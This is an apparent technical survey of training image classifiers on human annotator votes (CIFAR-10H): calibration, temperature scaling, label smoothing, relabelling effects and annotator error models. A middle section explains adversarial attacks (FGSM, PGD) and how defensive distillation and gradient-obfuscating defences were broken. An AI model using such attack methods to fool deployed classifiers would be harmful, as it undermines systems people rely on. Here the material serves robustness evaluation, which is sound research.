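| Labels for fine-tuning | Held-out images, against human votes | Held-out images, against recorded class | CIFAR-10.1 (v4), against recorded class |
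|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded class | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Human votes | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The values in the first column cannot fall below the entropy of the human votes, which is about 0.15 to 0.17 according to published figures. Training on the votes closed more than half of the remaining gap to that floor. It also lowered the loss of all eight networks on the newer images. But on held-out images from the original dataset, it made the fit to the recorded class slightly worse for seven networks and left it unchanged for one. These networks already picked the recorded class nearly every time, so training them on the annotators' doubt mostly added loss.

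Peterson and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the fine-tuned networks and say only that training on human votes did not reduce their accuracy. The network in *Same Target, Different Basins*, which was trained on only 8,000 images, gained about one point. Singh and colleagues, who started from an extensively pretrained model, found no gain. The accuracy gain may therefore depend on a shortage of training data. If a fifth of the votes on a photograph of a cat are for "dog", a poorly trained network may learn something about cats from those votes that a well-trained one has already learned from other photographs.

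### Resistance to attacks

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. To find one, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and changes every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

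$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x H(e_y, q(x))\right)$$

Here $e_y$ is the one-hot label for the recorded class. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Peterson and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned networks with $\epsilon = 4$, presumably on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The table lists the FGSM results from the largest gain in accuracy to the largest loss.

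| Network | Accuracy, recorded class | Accuracy, human votes | Change in points | Cross-entropy, recorded class | Cross-entropy, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
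| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Fine-tuning on votes instead of recorded classes raised accuracy under attack for five networks, lowered it for two and left it unchanged for one. Average accuracy rose by just under four percentage points to 24.5%, so the networks still got about three images in four wrong. Cross-entropy halved. Another attack, PGD, reduced every network's accuracy to 0% after fine-tuning on recorded classes and to 1% after fine-tuning on votes. Because the loss rose more slowly and then levelled off for the networks trained on votes, Peterson and colleagues conclude that "a much higher degree of effort is required" to attack them.

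That conclusion does not follow from the loss. A network that ignored the image and gave every class a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30 under any attack, lower than six of the eight results for human votes. For a more realistic example, suppose an attack has pushed the score of a wrong class 6 above that of the recorded class. The recorded class then has a probability of 0.0025, and the loss is 6.0. Dividing all the network's scores by two reduces the lead to 3, which raises the probability to 0.047 and lowers the loss to 3.05. The loss has roughly halved, as it did in the experiment, but the network still misclassifies the same altered image.

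Training on human votes keeps the gaps between class scores small, so it would probably lower the loss under attack even if it didn't make the classifier more robust. Accuracy under attack is better evidence of robustness, and it improved modestly under FGSM and hardly at all under PGD. Counting the steps PGD needs to change a prediction would measure the attacker's effort, but the researchers' curves show only how the loss grows with each step.

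### The precedent of defensive distillation

Soft labels had already misled researchers about robustness once. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation to protect networks against adversarial examples. The developer trains a network with its scores divided by a temperature, such as 100, and records its output probabilities as soft labels. A second network of the same design then trains on these labels at the same temperature. Because its scores are also divided, it must produce scores about a hundred times larger to match the labels. When the developer removes the division after training, these large scores make the network assign almost all the probability to one class for every input. The success rate of attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

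Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why an earlier attack had failed against distilled networks. The attack chose pixels by their effect on the class scores and gave equal weight to all changes in score. But raising a very low score from −100 to −90 has virtually no effect on the output, while lowering the top score from 10 to 0 can change it completely. Distillation made this flaw worse because it increased the average combined size of a network's scores from 5.8 to 482. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by the temperature again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. Their modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits against a distilled network, compared with 86% against an ordinary one.

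A month later, the same two researchers published three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). The attacks found an adversarial example for every image, whether or not the network had been trained with distillation. Distillation had therefore stopped particular attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reports that defensive distillation stopped FGSM, among other attacks. Defensive distillation has been broken, so a good result against FGSM is weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that fools the classifier.

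Other defenses had similar weaknesses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. In these defenses, the gradient an attacker would follow is missing, random or too small to use, but adversarial examples still exist.

The flaw in defensive distillation does not carry over directly to CIFAR-10H, because human votes do not inflate a network's scores. Still, Peterson and colleagues cite the original distillation paper as a reason to expect robustness from human labels, although Carlini and Wagner had refuted that paper three years earlier. Obfuscated gradients can hardly explain Peterson and colleagues' PGD result, though, because following the gradient was enough to fool the networks on 99% of images.

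Later studies of human soft labels, *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) and *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), also test robustness only with FGSM, a weak attack. The first again measures robustness by the loss after the attack. Nobody appears to have published a test of human labels against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

The closest evidence comes from label smoothing, which also softens the target. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, found that it improved robustness to several attacks, including FGSM and one of Carlini and Wagner's. But *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concluded that smoothing brings no "real robustness", because attacks using larger steps, restarts and different starting points still succeeded. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), label smoothing made a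 demonstration network look more robust to PGD than it was by hiding the gradient.

Softer targets may still help alongside adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. *Soften to Defend* (2024) combined adversarial training with a refined form of label smoothing and reported gains even against AutoAttack. Peterson and colleagues used no adversarial training, so their experiments don't show whether human votes would improve its results.

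### Calibration when people disagree

A classifier that is less confident when it is wrong should be better calibrated, but the ECE may not show it. As the hundred blurred animals showed, an ECE against one label per image penalizes a model for matching divided votes. Baan and colleagues measured this penalty with an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that outputs the vote shares. Their test items are sentence pairs with 100 votes each, from a dataset whose creators chose items that had divided earlier annotators. The oracle always picks the majority label, yet its ECE against those labels is 0.25. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, looks better calibrated than the oracle, with an ECE of 0.14.

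Annotators disagree less on CIFAR-10H. The top label's average vote share there is 0.954, so an oracle that reproduced the votes exactly would have an average confidence of 0.954 and an ECE of 0.046 against majority labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* reports an ECE of 0.019 for training on votes, less than half the oracle's, but doesn't state which labels it used as the reference.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the two distributions item by item. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance,

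$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

which is 0 for the oracle and at most 1. Temperature scaling shows how far this measure and the ECE can diverge. It lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, which looks like a near-complete success, but lowered the average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had a very large distance afterwards, and fewer had one close to zero. As a realistic standard, Baan and colleagues estimated each distribution from just 20 of the 100 votes. Those estimates came much closer to the full distribution than RoBERTa did, with or without temperature scaling.

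Tao and colleagues compute the ECE against labels drawn from the votes, one per image, and average it over 100 rounds of drawing. The oracle then scores close to zero, as it should. But the ECE compares averages over groups of images, so opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on two equally large sets of cat and dog images, one with unanimous votes and one where 60% of people chose the top label. Its confidence equals the average agreement, so the ECE is 0, but the total variation distance is 0.2 for every image.

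### Training on votes for contested images

People agree on most CIFAR-10H images, which leaves little disagreement for a network to match. Singh and colleagues therefore divided the dataset into ten bands by entropy and took up to 200 images from each. The resulting set of 1,103 images, CIFAR-10H-Hard, has about three times the average entropy of the full dataset. The researchers trained the small classifier on top of their fixed image model, DINOv2 Small, with ten random seeds.

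Training on the votes instead of majority labels lowered the KL divergence by about a third and raised the correlation between the model's entropy and human entropy from 0.353 to 0.493. In a linear fit, the model's entropy therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in human entropy, up from about an eighth. Most of the variation remains unexplained, although some of that must be sampling error in the votes. Accuracy was 78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with votes, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.55$).

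The improvement in KL divergence may partly reflect a difference in overall confidence. Singh and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each kind of label, and the majority-label classifier ended up with a learning rate ten times higher. They did not report results after temperature scaling, which could have corrected general overconfidence without retraining. Temperature scaling would probably have improved the entropy correlation less, because that correlation depends on which images the classifier is uncertain about.

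### Networks that never saw the votes

Tao and colleagues measured how much a correction after training can achieve. They started from two networks trained on single labels. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had an accuracy of 97.3%, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had 98.1%. They fitted each correction on half of the CIFAR-10H images and evaluated it on the other half. The ECE in the table is measured against labels drawn from the votes.

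| Correction | ECE, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy to votes, ResNet-50 | ECE, ViT-B/16 | Cross-entropy to votes, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97% | 0.692 | 4.99% | 0.678 |
| Temperature, from majority labels | 4.29% | 0.363 | 4.48% | 0.346 |
| Temperature, from smoothed majority labels | 1.57% | 0.293 | 2.37% | 0.285 |
| Temperature, from votes | 1.51% | 0.293 | 0.85% | 0.278 |
| Recombined scores, from majority labels | 4.46% | 0.395 | 4.70% | 0.394 |
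| Recombined scores, from votes | 1.25% | 0.271 | 0.72% | 0.255 |

Without correction, both networks have an ECE of about 5%, roughly what a network would get by giving every majority label a probability of 1. Fitting a temperature to majority labels lowers the cross-entropy considerably but barely improves the ECE. The choice of labels matters more than the flexibility of the correction. The last two rows show a more flexible correction, which uses 110 parameters to compute ten new scores from the old ones. It does worse than a single temperature when fitted to majority labels, but has the lowest cross-entropy of all when fitted to votes.

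The smoothed majority labels contain no information about disagreement. Tao and colleagues made them by averaging how far the network's confidence in the majority label fell below 1, then spreading that much probability evenly over the classes. With these labels, the temperature for ResNet-50 was 3.08, close to the 3.18 obtained from the votes. A developer can apparently estimate the right overall level of confidence without asking several people about each image. But a single temperature softens every output by the same rule, so it adds no information about which images people find hard. Tao and colleagues also found that the error left by ordinary temperature scaling grows steadily with the entropy of the votes.

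Another of their corrections converts the network's confidence directly into an expected vote share. It had the lowest ECE on ResNet-50, at 0.72%, but its cross-entropy of 0.340 was worse than with a temperature set using the votes. A model with an ECE near zero, even against human labels, can therefore still match those labels relatively poorly on individual images.

The corrected networks reached a cross-entropy of 0.26 to 0.29 with the votes. Peterson and colleagues got 0.26 to 0.35 by fine-tuning on votes. These figures don't show which approach would work better for the same network, because the networks and evaluation images differ and Tao and colleagues did not test training on votes. But they suggest that much of the improvement in calibration can be achieved without retraining.

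Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether networks trained on single labels are more uncertain about images that people disagree on. They fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families on CIFAR-10's single labels and compared the entropy of each network's output with the entropy of the human votes. The rank correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35, and averaging the entropies of all eight networks raised the correlation only to 0.36. They cite a 2025 study by Mendes, Romano and Garlan that also found a weak correlation, using one pretrained model for each of three datasets.

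These correlations are low, but even a perfect model could not reach 1. About a third of the images have a unanimous vote, so their entropies tie at zero, and many others differ only by a stray vote or two. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, training on votes raised the same kind of correlation only from 0.29 to 0.39. Comparing the entropies from two halves of the annotators would show how high the correlation could go, but Singh and Pakrashi do not report this.

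On 50.4% of the images, all eight networks chose the same class but people disagreed with one another. The comparison is uneven because it sets eight networks against about fifty people, and a single misplaced click counts as disagreement. The top label has 95.44% of the votes on average, so eight labels drawn at random from each image's votes would all match on at least $0.9544^8 \approx 69\%$ of images. The eight networks were unanimous on 83.5% of images, and all the annotators on only 35.7%. Networks do agree more than people, but much of the 50.4% arises because the group of people was larger. The networks' shared answer was wrong on only eight of the 5,044 images where they agreed and people did not.

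A high confidence threshold did not filter out the contested images either. Singh and Pakrashi kept the 84% of images on which the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95. The average entropy of the votes, as a share of its maximum, was 0.057 on these images and 0.075 on the whole dataset.

The correlations were higher on FER+, where they ranged from 0.41 to 0.55. FER+ is a set of small greyscale photographs of faces for which up to ten people each chose one of eight emotions. Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the FER+ networks may have benefited from training on majority labels, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on recorded classes. But the average entropy of the votes is also more than three times as high on FER+, so there is more real disagreement for a correlation to reflect. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

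The ViT-B/16 is larger than any network that Peterson and colleagues or Singh and Pakrashi tested, and its ECE without correction was no better than ResNet-50's. The findings of Tao and colleagues and of Singh and Pakrashi may not apply to vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, because neither group tested them.

A network's mistakes can be related to human disagreement even when correlations with human entropy are weak. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10's recorded classes and found that human votes tended to be more divided on the images the classifiers got wrong. A network can therefore fail on images that people find hard with little drop in confidence.

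*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether other measures of uncertainty give better warning of a network's errors. It separates the loss that even the best possible predictor would have from the regret, the additional loss of the actual network. If the votes represent the true distribution and the loss is cross-entropy, the unavoidable loss is the entropy of the votes and the regret is the KL divergence from them. An uncertainty score is useful here if it is high on the images where the network's predictions differ most from the votes.

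A comparison of fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, on CIFAR-10H and other datasets with repeated human labels, found that the ranking by regret differed greatly from the rankings by two common tests, detecting unfamiliar images and choosing which images to label next. Some methods ranked near the top on one criterion and near the bottom on another. The slight advantage of sampled labels at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore a poor guide to how well a network's uncertainty reflects its distance from human votes. Regret is also an imperfect standard because it counts any departure from the votes as a fault. A network that correctly identified a deer would have high regret on that image if most annotators had taken it for a horse.

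## Which part of the gain comes from human uncertainty

Human votes differ from recorded classes in several ways, any of which could explain why networks trained on votes do better. Votes are softer targets, and softening alone limits overconfidence. They also show which classes look alike, but a developer could learn that without asking fifty people about every photograph. Where the recorded class is wrong, the right class may get the most votes. If the main benefit is confidence that better matches accuracy, a simple correction to a finished network might achieve the same. Peterson and colleagues favour the explanation that the network learns from how people's uncertainty varies from image to image. *Same Target, Different Basins* shuffles the votes between images, but this can't separate the explanations because it also destroys each image's main label.

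### Softer targets and similar classes

Peterson and colleagues compared several targets by fine-tuning the eight networks already trained on CIFAR-10's training set. The targets were the recorded classes, mixup with its strength tuned separately for each network, one-hot labels sampled from each image's votes, and two kinds of human soft label. Image-level labels are the votes for each photograph. Class-level labels average the votes over all the photographs of a class, so every cat gets the same label. They capture that cats resemble dogs more than trucks, but not which cats people found hard to recognize. The table shows the cross-entropy for each target, averaged over the eight networks.

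| Target for fine-tuning | Held-out images, against votes | Held-out images, against recorded class | CIFAR-10.1 (v4), against recorded class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Recorded class | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Mixup of recorded classes | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Class-level votes | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Image-level votes | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Labels sampled from the votes | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

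Training on image-level votes instead of recorded classes lowered the cross-entropy to held-out votes by 0.22. Mixup achieved a little over a third of that reduction without any votes, and class-level labels achieved about two thirds. The rest required information about individual images, and image-level labels beat class-level labels by 0.07 to 0.09 on every network.

Per-image labels have an advantage because class-level labels spread uncertainty over every image in a class, even when people disagree about only a few. If 90 photographs of cats have unanimous votes and ten have votes split evenly between cat and dog, the class-level label is 0.95 cat and 0.05 dog for all hundred. A network that reproduced this label would have an average cross-entropy to the votes of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for one that reproduced each photograph's own votes.

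The advantage of image-level labels almost disappears on new images. On CIFAR-10.1, the two kinds of soft label differ by only 0.01 in loss, and two networks, PyramidNet and ResNet preact, did better with class-level labels. A developer who only wanted lower loss on new images could probably have collected far fewer votes, because estimating ten class averages takes much less data than estimating 10,000 separate distributions. Sampled labels had the lowest loss, but sampling also adds noise to training, so it is a less direct test of whether image-level information helps.

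Peterson and colleagues describe mixup as better than recorded classes but "less effective than any methods using human information". Their results contradict this for some networks. Mixup fitted the votes better than class-level labels did for ResNet (0.36 against 0.42), ResNet preact (0.40 against 0.44) and DenseNet (0.36 against 0.39). It fitted them worse than recorded classes did for Shake-Shake (0.63 against 0.51) and marginally worse for ResNeXt. For ResNet and ResNet preact, mixup also gave a lower loss on CIFAR-10.1 than image-level votes did. The published results have no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 deserve little weight, but mixup's effect clearly varies a lot between networks.

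The softness of human targets could also explain why they slightly increase loss on held-out images. Shake-Shake's cross-entropy to the recorded class on those images was 0.10 after fine-tuning on image-level votes and 0.07 after fine-tuning on recorded classes. On CIFAR-10.1, its loss was lower with votes, at 0.27 against 0.28. Class-level labels show the same pattern on average, with a larger increase in loss on the held-out images.

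Averaging the outputs of the eight networks before fine-tuning gave a cross-entropy to the votes of 0.41. This ensemble used no votes or extra images, yet it beat each of the eight networks fine-tuned on recorded classes and came close to the average for class-level labels. Peterson and colleagues use it as a stand-in for knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's output probabilities. They did not train a network on the ensemble's outputs. They conclude that the ensemble cannot replace human supervision. That is true of this ensemble, but Tao and colleagues later reached 0.29 with a single network and a temperature chosen without information about disagreement. Tao and colleagues used a different network and different evaluation images, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

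Peterson and colleagues also support human labels with "second best accuracy", which tests a network's second guess. Networks trained from scratch on image-level votes scored about 5% better on this measure than networks trained on recorded classes. But a network could learn from class-level labels that "dog" is a sensible second guess for a cat, and Peterson and colleagues did not report second best accuracy for networks trained on those labels.

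The comparison lacks label smoothing, the simplest way to soften a target. Kohli points out that studies of human soft labels have not compared them with a systematic range of smoothing strengths, though smoothing needs no human annotation. Smoothing would also help to interpret the class-level result. A class-level label gives the recorded class a probability of about 0.95 on average, and a smoothed label could give it the same probability while spreading the rest evenly over the other classes. Any difference in results would then come from information about similar classes rather than from softness.

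*Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* compares training on human labels with ordinary label smoothing. Smoothing gave better calibration and robustness when scored against CIFAR-10H, but not against CIFAR-10S, a related dataset for which annotators stated probabilities. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, training on votes improved cross-entropy over training on majority labels. Smoothing achieved just under half of that improvement, and mixup about 80%. Softening the labels accounts for a good part of the gain, but how much depends on the method, the network and the human labels used for scoring.

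### Votes that change the main label

Suppose a photograph has the recorded class deer, but 45 of 50 annotators call it a horse. If the annotators are right, a network trained on their votes gets a corrected main label as well as information about disagreement. A developer could get the same correction from the majority label. Such a change in an image's most frequent label after new annotation is a mode shift, and it can make soft labels look more useful than they are whenever the control uses the old labels. (Researchers can also search for wrong labels statistically, without a new round of annotation.)

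*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects using images of digits. The images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, whose creators generated images by blending the internal representations of two digits. Ambiguous-MNIST takes its label distributions from the output of an existing classifier rather than from people. The researchers selected a mixture of easy and hard images, about 5,500 in total.

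The researchers recruited 480 annotators, who each judged about 70 images and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. (An appendix gives 160 annotators from three countries. This is presumably the number per country, since the reported average of six judgments per image requires 480 people.) They excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks. In the main version of the soft label, a "yes" counts 1 and an "unsure" counts 0.5, and each annotator's values are scaled to sum to 1. Someone who answers "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 therefore contributes two thirds to 7 and one third to 1. If an annotator rejects all ten digits, the vote goes to an eleventh class, "not a digit". The soft label is the average over annotators.

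The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. Annotators agreed unanimously on 60% of the MNIST images and 19% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. Because the researchers picked so many hard images, the majority label would probably differ for less than 3% of MNIST as a whole.

Pavlovic and colleagues then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels, with six random seeds each. One network had a single hidden layer, another had two, and the third was LeNet, an early convolutional network. They measured accuracy against the new majority label. The change in accuracy from original to new majority labels shows the effect of relabelling. The change from new majority to soft labels shows the effect of adding disagreement, because the main label stays the same. The table gives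 these changes in percentage points. "Disputed" images are those on which annotators did not all agree.

| Images | Source of the change | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | New majority label | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| MNIST, unanimous | Soft label | +1.2 | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, disputed | New majority label | +1.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| MNIST, disputed | Soft label | +0.9 | +4.9 | +2.9 |
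| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | New majority label | +14.0 | +9.0 | +14.8 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | Soft label | +6.0 | +7.1 | +4.0 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | New majority label | +1.3 | +0.7 | +4.4 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | Soft label | +4.6 | +6.3 | +4.4 |

On MNIST, relabelling contributed almost nothing, and most of the gain came from the soft labels. But the gain was small, since only roughly 200 of the 457 test images are disputed and LeNet's 2.9-point improvement on them amounts to about six images. The improvement on disputed images was statistically significant for LeNet and the network with two hidden layers. Most of the other gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

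Relabelling mattered far more on Ambiguous-MNIST, especially for images on which people were unanimous and the generated label was often wrong. Soft labels still added 4 to 7 points for every network. The two effects are harder to separate than on MNIST because the original targets were already soft. Switching to the new majority label both corrected the main class and hardened the target, so the correction alone may have helped more than the table shows.

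Soft labels had a larger effect on how well the networks matched human uncertainty. The next table shows LeNet's results on disputed images, measured against the new soft labels.

| Dataset and measure | Original labels | New majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, KL divergence | 2.214 | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| MNIST, Brier score | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.189 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, KL divergence | 1.612 | 0.905 | 0.479 |
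| Ambiguous-MNIST, Brier score | 0.334 | 0.237 | 0.157 |

On disputed MNIST images, relabelling lowered LeNet's KL divergence from 2.214 to 1.661, and switching to soft labels with the same main label lowered it further to 0.669. Relabelling therefore accounts for about a third of the total reduction in KL divergence, though it did not improve accuracy, and for less than a tenth of the improvement in Brier score. The "not a digit" class may explain part of the difference between the two measures. It never appears in the original labels, so a network trained on them learns to give it almost no probability, which greatly increases the KL divergence wherever an annotator rejected all ten digits. On unanimous MNIST images, LeNet's KL divergence was about 0.18 with all three targets, so an average over the whole dataset would have understated the benefit.

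On Ambiguous-MNIST, relabelling produced more than half of LeNet's improvement on both measures. Comparing human soft labels only with the original targets would have made the whole improvement look like an effect of human uncertainty.

The comparison between training labels also favors whichever kind is used for testing. On the disputed images of Ambiguous-MNIST, LeNet got 88% right according to the dataset's generated labels when trained on those labels, and 59% when trained on human soft labels. When the human majority defined the right answer, the scores were 56% and 65%.

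Not every mode shift is a correction, either. If someone intended to write a 7 and most annotators read it as a 1, the original MNIST label records the writer's intention and the new one records how the digit looks to others. Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge this. Their accuracy figures measure agreement with observers. That is a reasonable goal for a study of human uncertainty, but it doesn't prove that the network identifies the digit better.

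The researchers also checked whether the networks were unsure about the same images as people. For LeNet on MNIST, the rank correlation between the network's confidence late in training and the share of unsure annotators was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.47 with majority labels. On Ambiguous-MNIST, the network with two hidden layers had correlations of −0.72 with soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the generated labels. The measurements track how networks learn their training images, so the networks may agree with people partly because they memorized the targets. But the generated labels were also soft and produced almost no agreement with people, so soft labels alone are not enough to produce it.

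Mode shift is a weakness in Peterson and colleagues' CIFAR-10H experiments because their control used recorded classes, but it is unlikely to explain most of their results. The recorded class's average vote share is almost as large as the most popular label's, so people cannot have rejected the recorded class on many images. *Same Target, Different Basins* removed the problem by using majority labels as the control, and training on votes still improved both accuracy and KL divergence.

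The digit results may not generalize to natural photographs or medical images, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that they do. They chose small networks and about 2,000 training images per dataset so that the networks could not memorize everything. Their only check on photographs used CIFAR-10S and four networks, including a small vision transformer. Confidence varied less between runs when the networks were trained on soft labels than on majority labels, but they present this check as preliminary and did not split the accuracy gain as they had for digits.

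### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling could compete with all of these targets because it leaves the trained network alone and only divides its scores by $T$:

$$q_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labeled examples held out from training. If the scores are 3 for cat and 0 for dog, $T = 2$ lowers the probability of cat from 0.95 to 0.82. Accuracy stays the same because $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes.

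In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the benefit of label distributions this kind of correction can provide. They used text data, 9,553 Instagram comments containing cyberbullying, each rated for severity by five crowd workers. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained two otherwise identical language models to predict whether a comment was mild, moderate or severe, one on majority labels and the other on label distributions. They then applied corrections of increasing complexity.

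Five ratings are a small sample, so even a model that predicted exactly how all possible annotators would split could not match those five perfectly. A simulation estimated the best achievable Brier score at 0.069. The last column shows how much of the gap between the uncorrected majority-label model's score and 0.069 each method closes.

| Training and correction | Brier score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
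| Majority labels, no correction | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority labels, temperature | 0.182 | 50% |
| Majority labels, larger correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Majority labels, 12-parameter correction fitted to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Label distributions, no correction | 0.155 | 62% |
| Label distributions, 12-parameter correction fitted to label distributions | 0.137 | 70% |

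Temperature scaling closed half the gap without label distributions. Training on the distributions added only three percentage points when both models had the 12-parameter correction. Bisharat and colleagues conclude that developers should correct an existing model before they consider retraining it.

The three points understate what training on label distributions can do, because the correction has already captured most of the same benefit. Without any correction, training on the distributions closes 62% of the gap, more than temperature scaling does. Correction and retraining are largely substitutes, but correction takes less compute and needs little annotation. Fitting its 12 parameters to one rating per comment worked as well as using all five, much as one vote per image was enough to fit the temperature in Tao and colleagues' experiments.

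The cyberbullying study also tested two ways of softening the majority label. Label smoothing at a strength of 0.1 closed only 10% of the gap, while a formula that favours neighbouring severity levels closed 56% and came close to training on real distributions. The formula uses information about which classes are similar, somewhat like the class-level labels for CIFAR-10H. But it may also have softened the labels more than smoothing did, and the study tested only one smoothing strength, so the results don't separate the benefit of similarity from the effect of the amount of softening.

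Results varied more on two other text datasets. Temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap on a dataset about irony but only 27% on one about abuse. Adding training on label distributions raised these figures to 67% and 32%, so temperature scaling supplied most of the improvement on both datasets.

For images, the closest counterparts compare ways of fitting a correction without retraining the network. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) trained three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, then fitted one temperature to single labels and another to CIFAR-10H votes for each network. Using the votes improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003, for example from 0.139 to 0.136 for the middle-sized network. On language tasks, the average improvement was 0.079.

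Tao and colleagues found a large drop in ECE when they fitted the temperature to votes instead of majority labels. This is consistent with the result above, because ResNet-50's Brier score barely moved in their experiment either, from 0.112 to 0.110, so the predictions for individual images stayed almost as far from the votes as before.

Tao and colleagues' results can also be roughly compared with those of the cyberbullying study. The lowest possible cross-entropy on CIFAR-10H is the entropy of the votes, about 0.16. With roughly 51 votes per image, the best possible Brier score given sampling error is below 0.002. The table applies these minimums to their ResNet-50. The larger correction for this model has 110 parameters because it handles ten classes instead of three.

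| Method | Comments, Brier gap closed | CIFAR-10H, cross-entropy gap closed | CIFAR-10H, Brier gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from majority labels | 50% | 62% | 7% |
| Larger correction, from label distributions | 67% | 79% | 9% |
| Training on label distributions, then the larger correction | 70% | not tested | not tested |

On images, temperature scaling after training greatly improves cross-entropy but barely improves the Brier score. Confident mistakes explain much of the difference. Suppose everyone calls an animal a cat and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.0001 and "dog" the rest. Raising "cat" to 0.05 reduces the cross-entropy from 9.2 to 3.0, but the Brier score only from 2.0 to 1.8, because the network still chooses the wrong class. A few such images can dominate the average cross-entropy, and temperature scaling reduces that part of the loss.

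Temperature scaling also adds no information about which images people find hard. Training on votes did raise the entropy correlation, in both *Same Target, Different Basins* and the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Both comparisons used majority labels as the control, so mode shift cannot explain the increase. Retraining doesn't always bring this benefit. In the cyberbullying study, a model's entropy identified contested comments barely better than chance (0.54, where guessing gives 0.50).

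The missing experiment on photographs is to train the same network on majority labels, labels smoothed at several strengths, class-level votes and image-level votes, then apply the same temperature correction to every version. If image-level votes still gave a better Brier score and entropy correlation on new images, the advantage would have to come from people's uncertainty about particular images. The existing CIFAR-10H votes are enough for this experiment.

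## How human errors enter the training target

Votes on individual images give a network more information than class averages do, but they also bring annotators' mistakes into the training target. A simple formula describes how those mistakes combine with justified doubt about what an image shows.

### Separating belief from mistakes

Imagine a careful, knowledgeable observer who studies image $x$ for as long as necessary. Let $\pi_k(x)$ be the probability that this observer gives to class $k$, and let $T_{kj}(x)$ be the probability that an annotator answers $j$ when the class is $k$. $T(x)$ is an annotator confusion matrix that can differ from image to image. In a very large crowd, the share of votes for class $j$ is then

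$$p_{\text{hum}}(j \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\, T_{kj}(x)$$

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) bases its theory of label noise (wrong labels in training data) on the same formula. If annotators never made mistakes, $T$ would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the votes would match $\pi$. The training loss is lowest when the output equals the target, so a network that learns perfectly reproduces $p_{\text{hum}}$, including any annotator errors introduced through $T$.

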